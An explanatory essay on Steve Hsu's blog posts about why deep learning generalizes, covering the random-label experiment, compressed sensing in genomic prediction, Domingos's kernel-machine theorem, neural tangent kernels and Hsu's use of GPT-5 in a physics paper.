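# Steve Hsu's blog posts on why deep learning works

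## Hsu's posts and the puzzle they address

Deep learning means training large adjustable mathematical functions, called neural networks, on examples until they can do a task such as recognizing images or translating text. It works far better than researchers had reason to expect from the older mathematics of learning, and they still disagree about why. Steve Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University, wrote about the question in a handful of posts on his blog Information Processing (Infoproc) between 2014 and 2021. Most are short, and most comment on other people's research. One, from February 2021, also draws a conclusion about where neural networks are likely to fail.

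Hsu studied at Caltech and Berkeley, was a Junior Fellow at Harvard, and held posts at Yale and the University of Oregon before moving to Michigan State, where he is professor of theoretical physics and of computational mathematics, science and engineering. His main research is in quantum field theory. He started the blog in October 2004. Around 2010, the falling cost of DNA sequencing led him to computational genomics, where he was already working on a machine learning problem. He wanted to find an algorithm that could use the genomes and recorded traits of perhaps a million people to work out how the genome determines those traits. His approach depended on a conjecture that only a small share of the genome affects any one trait. He has also co-founded several companies, including Genomic Prediction, and hosts the podcast Manifold, where he has discussed neural networks at much greater length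 than in these posts.

### The posts

At least five posts bear on why deep learning works.

- *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2014), of 16 August, is a few paragraphs about a conference session with the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, with links and a long quotation.
- *Information Theory of Deep Neural Nets* is a single sentence pointing to a talk on how a network compresses its input. The copy on Substack has no date. The year is probably 2017, because a talk on this subject by the computer scientist Naftali Tishby was going round among AI researchers that summer, as Quanta Magazine reported in *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017).
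- *Mathematical Theory of Deep Neural Networks (Princeton workshop)* (2018), of 27 January, consists of three sentences by Hsu and the organizers' announcement.
- *Gradient Descent Models Are Kernel Machines (Deep Learning)* (2021), of 7 February, opens with four dense paragraphs, which the trade site Machine Learning Times reprinted, and has a further note at the end.
- *Neural Tangent Kernels and Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2021), of 12 May, is mostly quotation from a paper's abstract and from Wikipedia. Hsu then adds three questions, which he calls naive, and some "notes to self".

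Hsu makes his own argument only in the February 2021 post. His notes from May are a working summary of someone else's proof, with his doubts about it. The other three posts just link to other work with a friendly comment, so they are weak evidence of what Hsu believes about the theories they link to.

### What a neural network is

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. If the input is a photograph, the first list holds the brightness of each pixel, and the second might hold ten scores, one for each kind of object the photograph could show. The network computes the second list from the first using layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, then applies a nonlinear rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. Without the nonlinear rule, any stack of layers would amount to one weighted sum, so extra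 layers would add nothing.

The weights and constants are the network's parameters. VGG, an image-recognition network from 2014, had more than 130 million of them, according to Quanta Magazine (2021), and some later networks have billions. VGG was trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs, so it had roughly a hundred parameters per example. Networks like this, with more parameters than training examples, are called overparameterized.

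Training means choosing the parameters. The physics talk *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* treats this as function approximation: there is some desired function, known only through pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and the learning algorithm tunes the network until it fits those pairs. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. One first defines a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on the training examples, and then repeats the step

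w(s+1) = w(s) − ε∇L(w(s)),

which is how Pedro Domingos, in *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, writes it. (Domingos is the computer scientist whose paper prompted Hsu's February 2021 post.) Here w(s) stands for all the weights at step s, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The procedure can be illustrated with a one-parameter model, f(x) = wx. The only training example is x = 2 with correct answer 6, and the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the slope of the loss is −16, so with ε = 0.1 the first step raises w to 2.6. The slope there is −3.2, and the next step raises w to 2.92. The weight is approaching 3, the value that gives the correct answer. Training a real network adjusts millions of weights at once in the same way.

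The network that interested Hsu in 2014 had over a million weights. Schmidhuber's group had trained it to drive a car in a video game, using the pixels of the driver's view to produce steering and pedal commands. As Hsu pointed out in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, it had no physics programmed into it, and its score depended mainly on the time between crashes. It learned to get round the track in fewer than 10,000 training sessions.

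The group trained the network by evolutionary search, which tries out variants and keeps the better ones, rather than by gradient descent. Such methods had worked with hundreds of parameters but not with millions. Hsu quotes Schmidhuber's explanation that the group searched over short, compressed descriptions of networks, each of which unpacks into a huge network. On this account, the million weights are a poor guide to how hard the problem was, since the search never had to set them one by one. Hsu does not develop the point, and mentions only that Schmidhuber has also worked on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours hypotheses with shorter programs. He also does not report how the network drove on a track that was new to it, so the example is evidence that a search over a very large network can succeed, but little evidence of how well the network performs on new tracks.

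### The random-label experiment

The real puzzle is why trained models generalize, meaning that they are accurate on examples they were not trained on. A model is useful only if it does this. In 2016, *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, by Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues, reported an experiment that showed how poorly researchers understood generalization.

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The researchers replaced the true label of each training image with a random one, so that one picture of a frog might be labelled a truck and another a ship. They then trained ordinary image-recognition networks on these images without changing the training settings. One of these,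 a small version of Google's Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100 percent accuracy on the randomly labelled training set. It scored about 10 percent on the test images, no better than guessing, because the random labels gave it nothing to generalize from. The perfect training score is surprising because the network could get it only by memorizing 50,000 arbitrary answers. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

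With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 percent in training, and it scored about 86 percent on the test images.

To see what this did to the standard explanation, it helps to have that explanation in front of one. Learning theory accounted for generalization by the limits of the model. If a family of functions is too limited to fit noise, then a member of it that fits the training data has probably found something real. The simplest version concerns a finite family F and n training examples drawn at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training error and true error is, for every function in F at once, no larger than

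√((ln|F| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

The bound is useful when n is large compared with the logarithm of the size of the family. If the family can fit any labelling of the n training images into ten categories, F must contain at least 10ⁿ functions, one for each labelling, so ln|F| is at least 2.3n. The n then cancels and the bound exceeds 1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can never exceed 1. More refined measures of a family's richness have the same problem, since they also depend on how well the family can fit noise.

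Theorists knew well before 2016 that neural networks could in principle represent wild functions. Many hoped that training kept the networks away from them, perhaps with help from regularization, which discourages complicated solutions by various means, such as a penalty on large weights. The experiment weakened that hope because the ordinary training procedure produced a wild function when one was needed to fit the labels. Zhang and colleagues also tested regularization directly. On the true labels, switching off the weight penalty and the random cropping of images lowered Inception's test accuracy only from about 89 to about 86 percent. Regularization therefore helps a little, but most of the generalization occurred without it. The paper's abstract, which Loweimi reproduces in *On The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, lists both the properties of the model family and regularization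 as failed explanations.

Classical theory held that models of intermediate complexity should generalize best. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* describes a common proposal for reconciling part of this theory with the evidence: gradient descent may itself be biased towards simpler functions, and learn complicated ones only when the data require them. That fits the random-label result, but it doesn't explain what "simpler" means or how the bias arises.

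### Three questions in one

"Why does deep learning work?" combines three questions that have quite different answers. Hui Jiang, in *Deep Learning Theory*, labels them expressiveness, optimization and generalization. Expressiveness is whether a network can represent the right function at all. Optimization is whether training will find that function if the network can represent it. Generalization is whether the function that training finds will perform well on new data.

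The first question has had a good answer since 1989, when the mathematician George Cybenko proved that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy, if the layer is large enough. Jiang counts the question as solved. Hsu takes the same view in a lecture to theoretical physicists at Oxford, which he later released on Manifold, and calls networks "extremely expressive". The random-label experiment suggests they may even be too expressive.

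Training is harder to explain. No efficient method is known for finding the best weights in the worst case, even for a small network. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers worried that gradient descent would get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that is far from the best but that no small change improves. Hsu gives the usual reply in the Oxford lecture. At a true local minimum, the loss has to curve upwards in every direction, and a network with millions of weights has millions of directions, so they are very unlikely to all curve upwards at once. If each direction were a fair coin toss, the chance of even a hundred of them all curving upwards would be one in 2¹⁰⁰.

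The directions are not independent coin tosses, however, and a physicist in the audience raised a good objection. Glasses also have an enormous number of directions in which to move, yet a simulated glass gets stuck as it moves downhill in energy. Hsu suggested that the glass might only be slowing down, or that physical systems might be special because of their symmetries. The questioner answered that spin glasses, which have random interactions and hardly any symmetry, are thought to get stuck even more easily. Counting directions therefore seems not to be the whole explanation. Hsu did not claim that it was. He said people believe the explanation mainly because networks sometimes slow down during training but never seem to get fully stuck.

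Hsu's May 2021 post, *Neural Tangent Kernels and Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning*, discusses a more rigorous answer to the same question. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler had proved that training becomes simple in the limit of infinitely wide layers, and Hsu sketches why. A network with layers of width w has on the order of w² parameters. With so many parameters, training needs to change each one by only about 1/w. Over such small distances, the network's output changes almost in proportion to the changes in its weights. A loss like the squared error is then shaped like a bowl, with no local minima above the global minimum, and gradient descent reaches the lowest possible loss in polynomial time. Hsu adds that the result depends on the choice of loss function, and that the proof may need the width to be large relative to the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the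 kernel that governs the training. In the Oxford lecture, he also warned that when he was following the subject, it was unclear whether real models are wide enough for the theory to describe them.

Even a complete answer here would not resolve the third question. The networks trained on random labels also minimized the training loss, but they were useless on new images.

The information bottleneck post belongs under generalization, since Tishby proposed that networks generalize because they compress the input. In the 2018 post, Hsu does not separate the questions and says only that deep learning would benefit from a better theoretical understanding of "why it works so well". The February 2021 post is directly about generalization. Zhang and colleagues kept the network and the training procedure the same, and test accuracy fell from about 86 percent to about 10 percent when the labels lost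 their connection to the images, so the difference came from the data. In *Gradient Descent Models Are Kernel Machines (Deep Learning)*, Hsu likewise credits success on unfamiliar examples to the regularity of what he calls the ground truth mechanism, the real process, such as a law of nature, that generates the data.

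## Why structure in the data makes learning possible

Hsu had already faced a simpler version of this problem in his own research. A human genome has about three billion positions, and a trait such as height could depend on all of them. No study has close to three billion participants, so nobody could estimate every effect without making some assumption. Hsu conjectured that only a small share of the positions affects any one trait. When a reader asked about this under his post *The human genome as a compressed sensor* (2013), he replied that it would be surprising if every position affected a given trait, and that early genetic studies suggested otherwise.

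This property is called sparsity, and it matters because a sparse signal can be recovered from fewer measurements than unknowns, using mathematics called compressed sensing. Hsu learned about the field partly from the mathematician Terence Tao, who lectured on it at the University of Oregon in the early 2010s. Hsu realized it could apply to genomes.

### Fewer people than variables

The model is simple. Each person's trait is a weighted sum of the genetic variants that the person carries, plus noise. If there are more variants than people, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well. L1-penalized regression, also known as the lasso, chooses among them by minimizing

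½‖y − Xβ‖² + nλ Σ|βⱼ|.

Here y lists the traits of n people, X records how many copies of each variant they carry, and β lists the effects to be estimated. The first term measures how badly the model fits. The second penalizes each effect in proportion to its size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Take three variants, A, B and C, and only two people. One person has one copy of A and two of B. The other has two copies of B and one of C. Both are 6 cm taller than someone with none of the three. If a, b and c are the effects per copy, then

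a + 2b = 6 and 2b + c = 6.

Effects of 2, 2 and 2 cm fit perfectly, as do 6, 0 and 6 cm, and 0, 3 and 0 cm. Their sizes total 6, 12 and 3 cm, and no other solution has a total as low as 3. Without noise, the method therefore attributes the extra height to B alone. A penalty on the squares of the effects would instead give about 0.67, 2.67 and 0.67 cm, spreading the extra height across all three variants. Squaring makes the penalty on a small effect tiny, so removing the effect completely reduces the penalty very little. The L1 penalty falls at the same rate all the way down to zero, so it favors removing small effects completely.

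The method works only if the true explanation is sparse. In this example, it finds the right answer whenever a single variant is responsible. But if A and C each added 6 cm, it would still pick B, and the mistake would be undetectable from the two people's heights because both explanations fit them exactly.

For larger problems, theorems say how many people are enough. If s variants out of p have an effect, and the matrix of genotypes is suitable, one needs roughly

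n > C s log p,

where C is a constant that depends on the noise. The older rule of thumb was that n had to exceed p. Under the new one the total number of variants hardly matters: going from one million variants to ten million raises log p by only a sixth. As Hsu explains in *The human genome as a compressed sensor*, the method does nearly as well as if an oracle had revealed in advance which variants matter.

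The cleanest theorems about compressed sensing assume that the entries of the matrix are independent random numbers, but neighbouring genetic variants tend to be inherited together, so it wasn't obvious that the method would work on human genomes. Hsu and his co-authors tested this in *Applying compressed sensing to genome-wide association studies* (Vattikuti, Lee and colleagues, 2014), using the real genotypes of 12,464 people at 693,385 variants. They combined the genotypes with simulated traits, so they knew which variants had an effect. In one set of simulations, 125 of 8,027 variants had an effect. The method needed about 1,500 people to pick out the right variants when genes determined the trait completely, and about 5,000 when genes accounted for only half of the variation. Their rule of thumb for the second, more realistic case is thirty people per causal variant. Variants that are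 inherited together did cause errors, but the method tended to choose a close neighbour of the right variant.

The same researchers also tested the method on real height data from 12,454 people and found no sign that the sample was large enough. By their rule, that meant height depends on at least 400 variants. With a much stronger penalty, the method selected 20 variants, 14 of which lay near positions that a study of about 180,000 people had linked to height.

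### Predicting height

A large enough sample became available in July 2017, when UK Biobank released the genotypes of nearly 500,000 people. In *Accurate Genomic Prediction Of Human Height*, Lello, Avery and colleagues (2017), again including Hsu, trained an L1-penalized model on about 453,000 of them. The model used some 20,000 variants. In people held out of training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with actual height and accounted for about 40 percent of the variation. Most people's actual height was within about 3 cm of the prediction.

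The predictor explained less of the variation in bone density (20 percent) and educational attainment (9 percent). It also lost some accuracy on a separate American sample. With only the variants available in both datasets, the correlation was about 0.58 in Britain and 0.54 in the United States.

This is good evidence that a sparse linear model can predict height, but weaker evidence that it can do so with fewer people than variables. To save computing time, Lello and colleagues first tested the 645,589 variants one at a time and kept at most the 100,000 most promising, so the final regression had more people than variables. The 20,000 selected variants also shouldn't be read as a list of causes. At thirty people per causal variant, a sample of 453,000 would be enough to identify about 15,000, and the researchers accept that some of their selections are probably false positives. A predictor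 can still work despite such errors, as long as the wrong variants usually occur with the right ones.

Genes to Genomes' *From sequence to centimeters* reports that Hsu thought the height predictor captured almost all the heritability one could expect to find, and that he forecast that, with enough data, similar prediction might be possible for most traits in as little as five years. Height prediction has held up, with newer predictors that use the same method reaching correlations of about 0.63 in Europeans and 0.65 in Taiwanese people. Asthma prediction has been much less successful. Given one person with asthma and one without, the newer predictors give the higher score to the person with asthma about 61 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

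### Why so few parameters are enough

Hsu's genomic model was linear, and the variables in which the problem is sparse were known from the start. A neural network has neither advantage. No small subset of pixels determines whether a photograph shows a cat, so if structure in the data explains deep learning, that structure must be less obvious. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick tried to identify it in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016, revised 2017). Hsu seems not to have written about this paper, but it argues explicitly for the sort of regularity that he assumes in his February 2021 post.

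Lin and colleagues start by counting the possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels per pixel. There are 256^1,000,000 of them, a number with about 2.4 million digits. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each image, yet networks with millions of parameters or fewer do the job well. Networks have many parameters relative to their training examples, which is the basis of the complaint that they have too many. But they have very few relative to the number of conceivable rules, and this is what Lin and colleagues mean by "cheap" learning.

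They argue that the rules people care about are a tiny and special minority because of how the world produces data. They take the negative logarithm of the probability of an image given its category, which physicists would call a Hamiltonian, and write it as a polynomial in the pixel values. In physics, such polynomials usually have a low degree, between 2 and 4. Most of the possible terms are also absent because of locality, which means that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings. Many of the remaining terms share a coefficient because of symmetry, which means that the same rule holds everywhere.

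One example is a microphone that records air pressure at n successive moments. Without restrictions, the polynomial in these n pressures could have infinitely many coefficients. If its degree is at most 2, it has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, or 501,501 for a thousand moments. If, in addition, only neighbouring moments interact, a few thousand remain, and if the rule is also the same at all times, only three remain.

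A network must then be able to compute polynomials cheaply, and for that it has to multiply. Four units are enough. If σ is the smooth nonlinear rule that each unit applies, and σ₂ is its second derivative at zero (which must not itself be zero), then

[σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)] / 4σ₂ ≈ uv.

The formula works because, for small inputs, σ is close to a constant plus a linear term plus a squared term. The constant and linear terms cancel, and the squared terms combine as (u + v)² − (u − v)², which is a multiple of uv. To multiply larger numbers, one scales them down first and scales the result back up. With the exponential function as σ, multiplying 2 by 3 gives 6.13 if both are first divided by 10, and 6.001 if both are divided by 100.

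### Why depth helps

The same gate explains one advantage of having many layers. To multiply n numbers, a deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, using about 4n units. Lin and colleagues proved that a network with a single layer between input and output needs 2ⁿ units, which for twenty numbers is more than a million, compared with about 80 for the deep network.

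"Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?" argues that depth suits real data because nature also works in steps. In its example from cosmology, about ten numbers, such as the density of dark matter, determine the pattern of density fluctuations in the early universe. That pattern determines the background radiation, which mixes with radio noise from our galaxy before a satellite records it. The final dataset has about a trillion numbers, but each step follows a fairly simple rule. A deep network can undo the steps one at a time, discarding irrelevant detail.

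None of this proves that a trained network will generalize. The paper distinguishes what a network can express, how many units it needs, and how quickly it can learn good parameters, and addresses the first two. The compressed sensing theorem behind Hsu's genomic work includes the number of people, n, and gives the conditions under which a particular procedure will recover the truth. The multiplication theorems involve no training examples or training procedure, and establish only that a small network with the right weights exists. In the random-label experiment, a single network could represent both the true labels and arbitrary ones, so the existence of good weights cannot explain why training finds them.

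Even the four-unit gate is hard to learn. Shah (2024), in *Survey on "why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, trained one with a standard form of gradient descent and could not get it to shrink its inputs much more than tenfold. At tenfold, the gate gives 6.13 for 2 times 3. A slightly deeper network with 75 parameters learned to multiply well. Shah also cites experiments in which shallow networks came close to deep ones or beat them when researchers trained them to imitate a deeper network. Depth may therefore help partly by making good weights easier to find, which the theorems don't address.

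Another problem is that a law can be simple in the variables that govern a process but very complicated in the variables that someone happened to record. Shah gives the example of predicting how well a crop will grow, which is easy with the right facts about soil and climate but much harder if one knows only how other crops did in earlier years. Lin and colleagues concede that if some of the variables of a simple system are discarded, the distribution of the rest will usually be complicated.

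### Data made by people

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a broader objection in 2016. He agreed that learning is easier when a learner's biases match regularities in the world, a point he said he and others had made before, but he thought physics explained less than the paper's admirers supposed. He argued that living things, minds and societies organize themselves, and that many of the patterns that matter to people lack properties such as symmetry and locality. He thought this was why deep networks did best on sensory data like images and sound, which physical law shapes more directly, and why simple deep networks would not be adequate for general intelligence.

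The part about sensory data has not held up well. Text is a clear example of data that minds and societies make, and deep networks now handle it extremely well. Lin and colleagues had expected something like this, arguing that drawings, text and music should resemble the natural data that inspired them far more than they resemble random functions. Text also has layers of structure that a deep network can use. In BERT, an early language model that Shah discusses, some components in the early layers attend to the next word, while some in the later layers follow complex grammatical relations.

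Goertzel was more convincing about the explanation. Nobody has derived English grammar from the degree of the polynomials in particle physics, and the success of language models doesn't make such a derivation any more likely. Their success suggests that text is highly regular, but that regularity may have little to do with physics. In his defence, language models also have a more elaborate design than the simple networks he was criticizing. Hsu's 2021 argument is unaffected either way, because it requires the process behind the data to be regular, regardless of where the regularity comes from.

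### The learner must prefer simple functions

Regular data alone are not enough. Suppose a network must learn a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer from seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. If the training data give the right answers for 64 combinations, 2⁶⁴ rules fit them perfectly, and these rules include every possible set of answers for the other 64. A learner that chose among them at random would get about half of the remaining answers right, however simple the true rule was. Hsu's genomic method avoids this because its L1 penalty explicitly favors sparse solutions. Ordinary network training has no such explicit preference, yet networks generalize fairly well even without a penalty on large weights.

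The Oxford physicist Ard Louis and his colleagues Chris Mingard, Henry Rees and Guillermo Valle-Pérez studied this seven-input problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They set a network's weights at random, without training it, and recorded which rule the network computed. Simple rules, meaning those whose list of 128 answers compresses well, came up far more often than complicated ones. The number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of description, so complicated rules far outnumber simple ones, but the network's bias toward simple rules was strong enough to cancel this difference in numbers.

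The researchers could also weaken the bias by spreading the random weights more widely. With a wide enough spread, the network enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which a small change in the input can completely change the output. Both kinds of network could fit the training data perfectly. When the true rule was simple, networks with the strong bias did well on unseen inputs, and chaotic ones did much worse. The bias towards simplicity didn't help when the true rule was complicated.

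The researchers used each rule's frequency in untrained networks and its fit to the data to predict, fairly accurately, which rules gradient descent would find. So at least in this small problem, much of the preference for simplicity exists before training starts, and gradient descent does not have to create it. Networks that recognize photographs can compute far too many functions for anyone to count them this way, so the evidence about them is less direct.

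## The 2021 post on kernel machines and the limits of generalization

Hsu's February 2021 post comments on a formula from Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). The formula shows how much each training example contributed to a model's answer on a new input. It covers almost any model trained by gradient descent, including large networks, whose functions nobody can usefully write down.

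A kernel is a function K(x, x') that scores how similar two inputs are for the purpose of prediction. A kernel machine predicts by comparing the new input x with every training example xᵢ and adding up the results:

y = b + Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ).

The weight aᵢ is how much example i counts, and b is a constant. Kernel machines are older and simpler than deep networks, and mathematicians understand them much better, but they usually perform worse. It was therefore surprising to hear that deep networks belong to the same family.

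### From gradient descent to a weighted sum

Suppose the steps of gradient descent are extremely small. The parameters w then follow a smooth path, which mathematicians call a gradient flow:

dw/dt = −∇L(w).

Now pick any input x, whether or not it is in the training set, and watch the model's output y(x) as the parameters move. Let ∇y(x) be the list of numbers saying how much the output would change per small change in each parameter. By the chain rule,

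dy/dt = ∇y(x) · dw/dt = −∇y(x) · ∇L(w).

The loss is a sum over training examples, so its gradient is a sum too. Example i contributes L′ᵢ∇y(xᵢ), where L′ᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output on that example. (For half the squared error, this is just the output minus the correct answer.) Substituting gives

dy/dt = −Σ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, x') = ∇y(x) · ∇y(x').

Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. It is large when changing the same parameters moves the outputs on x and xᵢ in the same direction, so correcting the model on xᵢ also changes its output on x.

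Adding up these changes over the whole of training, from the untrained model's output b, gives

y = b − Σ ∫ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

Domingos completes the derivation with two definitions. The path kernel K(x, xᵢ) is the integral of Kₜ(x, xᵢ) over training, and aᵢ is the average of −L′ᵢ over training, weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ). The last equation then has the form of a kernel machine.

Domingos's result holds for any number of layers and any way of connecting them, provided that the output changes smoothly with the parameters. It depends on the size of the training steps, and Domingos left open how well it holds when they are not tiny. For classifiers, *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version that covers finite networks trained with steps of ordinary size.

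### One parameter and one example

One example is the model y = wx, starting at w = 0 and trained by gradient flow on the single point (1, 1), with half the squared error as the loss. The output at x changes by x per unit change in w, so the tangent kernel between x and the training input is x × 1 = x throughout training. The weight follows dw/dt = 1 − w, which gives w = 1 − e⁻ᵗ. As w approaches 1, the prediction at x = 3 approaches 3.

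The kernel formula gives the same answer. At t = 10 the path kernel between 3 and the training example is 30, the average of −L′ is about 0.1, and their product is about 3.

That prediction is right if the true law is y = x, but if it is y = x², the right answer is 9. Both laws pass through (1, 1), so the training data could not determine which one was true.

Other kernels extrapolate differently. The kernel K(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²/2) shrinks toward zero as x and x' move apart, so far from the training data a model's predictions return to its starting output. With a starting output of zero, a model trained on the same point would predict about 0.14 at x = 3 and 0.0003 at x = 5.

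### Hsu's argument

In the paragraphs that Machine Learning Times reprinted, Hsu reads the theorem roughly as follows.

1. Two inputs are similar if they have similar effects on the model's parameters during training.
2. The model's answer on a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples.
3. So a network will probably do badly on an input that the kernel scores as very different from every training example, unless the ground truth mechanism is regular.
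4. If one knows how complex the ground truth is, for instance its number of dimensions, one can bound the amount of data that training needs.

He also remarks that all the nonlinearity of deep learning sits in the kernel, since the contributions of the examples simply add up.

The fading kernel shows most clearly how the third claim follows. When every similarity is close to zero, the sum is nearly zero too, so the output is roughly b, which the model had before training. Domingos similarly thinks the theorem helps explain why deep networks can fail abruptly as inputs move away from the nearest training example.

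But y = wx goes wrong in another way. Under its tangent kernel, x = 3 is three times as similar to the training example as that example is to itself. The new input isn't far away by the kernel's measure, but the prediction is still off by 6 if the truth is quadratic. Hsu's condition about regularity doesn't quite cover this either, because a quadratic law is just as regular as a linear one. The model predicts correctly when the truth is linear because the truth then has the *same* regularity as the kernel. I think this is the most useful form of his claim, although it is stronger than what he wrote.

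### Is it really a kernel machine?

In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has one weight, which stays the same for every new input. In Domingos's formula, the weight aᵢ is an average that depends on x, so each new input has its own set of weights. Domingos mentions this only in a remark after the proof, but it is important because any function f can be written in this form if the weights may vary freely with x: with m training examples, set aᵢ = f(x)/(mK(x, xᵢ)) wherever the kernel is not zero, and the sum equals f(x).

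Training determines Domingos's weights, so they can't be chosen freely. The theorem correctly describes how each example moved the output. But the form of the equation alone doesn't limit what a network can learn, and guarantees proved for ordinary kernel machines don't automatically apply here. Domingos also offers a version with the loss slopes inside the kernel, which makes all the weights equal to −1. That kernel depends on the labels, and K(x, x') need not equal K(x', x), so it isn't a measure of similarity in the usual sense.

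The kernel also changes during training, because its features are the gradients of a predefined function and those gradients depend on the current parameters. This counts against Domingos's argument that deep networks only select from features fixed in advance. He had taken his result to cast doubt on the common view that they discover new representations of their data. Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025) report in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* that a trained network's tangent kernel, used on its own, often does as well as the full network or better. Gradient descent therefore seems to learn a good kernel.

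If training decides which inputs count as similar, Hsu's claim could become impossible to refute, because one could explain any success by saying that the new input was similar to something in the training set, and any failure by saying that it wasn't. One could avoid this by scoring test inputs on their similarity to the training set before checking whether the network does worse on the dissimilar ones. This is possible because computing the kernel doesn't require the correct answer on the new input. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* shows that computing the kernel is feasible, at least for small image classifiers.

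### When the kernel stays fixed

These objections do not apply in the infinite-width limit that Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler analysed in 2018. In that limit, a network's tangent kernel converges to a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel, and stays constant throughout training. Sutherland (2024) explains in *Neural Tangent Kernels* that, with suitable starting weights, squared loss and a small learning rate, a very wide network becomes equivalent to regression with a kernel defined by its architecture.

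The errors on the training set can be split into components, one for each eigenvector of the kernel. Each component shrinks over training time t as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. A component with eigenvalue 1 falls to 1 percent of its original size by about t = 4.6, while one with eigenvalue 0.01 takes until about t = 460. The network therefore learns the components with larger eigenvalues first, and it may never learn the rest if training stops early.

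The drawback is that the network does no feature learning, meaning that training doesn't change how it represents its inputs. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* points out that researchers have found small networks of finite width that outperform their equivalent tangent kernels. Together with the result of Schwab and colleagues, this suggests that much of the gap comes from how training changes the kernel.

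AIhub's *A first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021) describes a law that helps show how large the tradeoff between learning different patterns can be. Each of the kernel's basic patterns gets a score from 0, if the trained model captures none of it, to 1, if it captures all of it. For a fixed neural tangent kernel, the scores add up to exactly the number of training examples, so with a given number of examples, learning more of one pattern means learning less of another.

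Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 numbers, all either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of two of them. There are 499,500 possible pairs. Before training, a fully connected network treats every pair the same, so its fixed kernel gives all their products the same score. Even if all of the kernel's learning capacity went to these products, 250,000 examples would let it capture only about half of the correct product.

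Yet the ground truth in this example is simple. Identifying one pair out of 499,500 takes 19 yes-or-no answers, so no learner could be sure of the pair from fewer than 19 examples, but 19 is far less than 250,000. Hsu is right that the complexity of the ground truth sets a bound on the data, but that bound is a minimum, and how far above it a learner ends up depends on the kernel. A network that can discover which inputs matter could do much better, for the same reason that the L1 penalty helped with height.

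A network can exceed this limit only if it changes its kernel in response to the labels. Finite width alone isn't enough. In the experiments that AIhub describes, the scores of four kinds of ordinary fully connected network also added up to roughly the number of examples.

In October 2021, after a talk by the physicist Dan Roberts, Hsu accepted that the infinite-width limit apparently fails to capture how realistic networks behave. He wrote that the desired properties appear only with the first correction for finite width. In Roberts's theory, the size of that correction depends on the ratio of a network's depth to its width.

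### Einstein and abstract similarity

Hsu added a note about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence, to the February post. He suggests that special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, may have been "similar" at an abstract level to mathematics that Einstein already knew. The example is relevant because readers might well conclude from Hsu's argument that networks can never have a really new idea.

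The mathematics of rotation resembles that of special relativity, except for one sign. Rotating a sheet of paper changes the coordinates of a point on it but not x² + y². For example, the point (3, 4) can become (5, 0), and the total is 25 both times. In special relativity, switching between steadily moving observers preserves (ct)² − x², where c is the speed of light. An event with ct = 5 and x = 3 for one observer has ct = 4 and x = 0 for another moving at 60 percent of the speed of light relative to the first, and the result is 16 both times.

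Domingos's paper contains a simpler example of the same thing. The peaks of a sine wave can be any distance apart, but a model's gradients may be similar at all of them, so the peaks can be close neighbours under the kernel. *Symmetry as Bias*, an older NASA paper on rediscovering relativity by computer, gives some support to Hsu's account of the history. It describes the principle of invariance as central to Einstein's strategy. The laws of physics stay the same when one rotates or shifts the frame of reference, and Einstein required them to stay the same between frames in relative motion too.

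Still, the resemblance is much easier to see in hindsight. Hermann Minkowski gave the theory its geometrical form only in 1908. Plenty of false theories resemble familiar mathematics too, so Einstein couldn't have known from the similarity that this one was right. *LLMs can't jump* (2026), from Google DeepMind, offers a rival account in which Einstein made a creative leap to a new rule, using thought experiments to tie abstract symbols to physical sensation. Neither account includes a measurement of how far the idea was from what Einstein had already learned.

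### Hsu's experiment with GPT-5

In 2025 Hsu tried something of this kind himself. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he recounts testing language models on a 2014 paper of his about nonlinear quantum mechanics, in which a system's evolution depends on its own state. He reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 summarized the paper perfectly, then proposed studying the problem with a formalism that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger developed in the 1940s. Hsu used one set of model instances to generate steps and another to check them, and *Physics Letters B* published the result as *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025). He believes it is the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI. In the article's acknowledgements, however, he describes a more modest role for AI, saying he used it mainly for checking, formatting and exploring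 related work.

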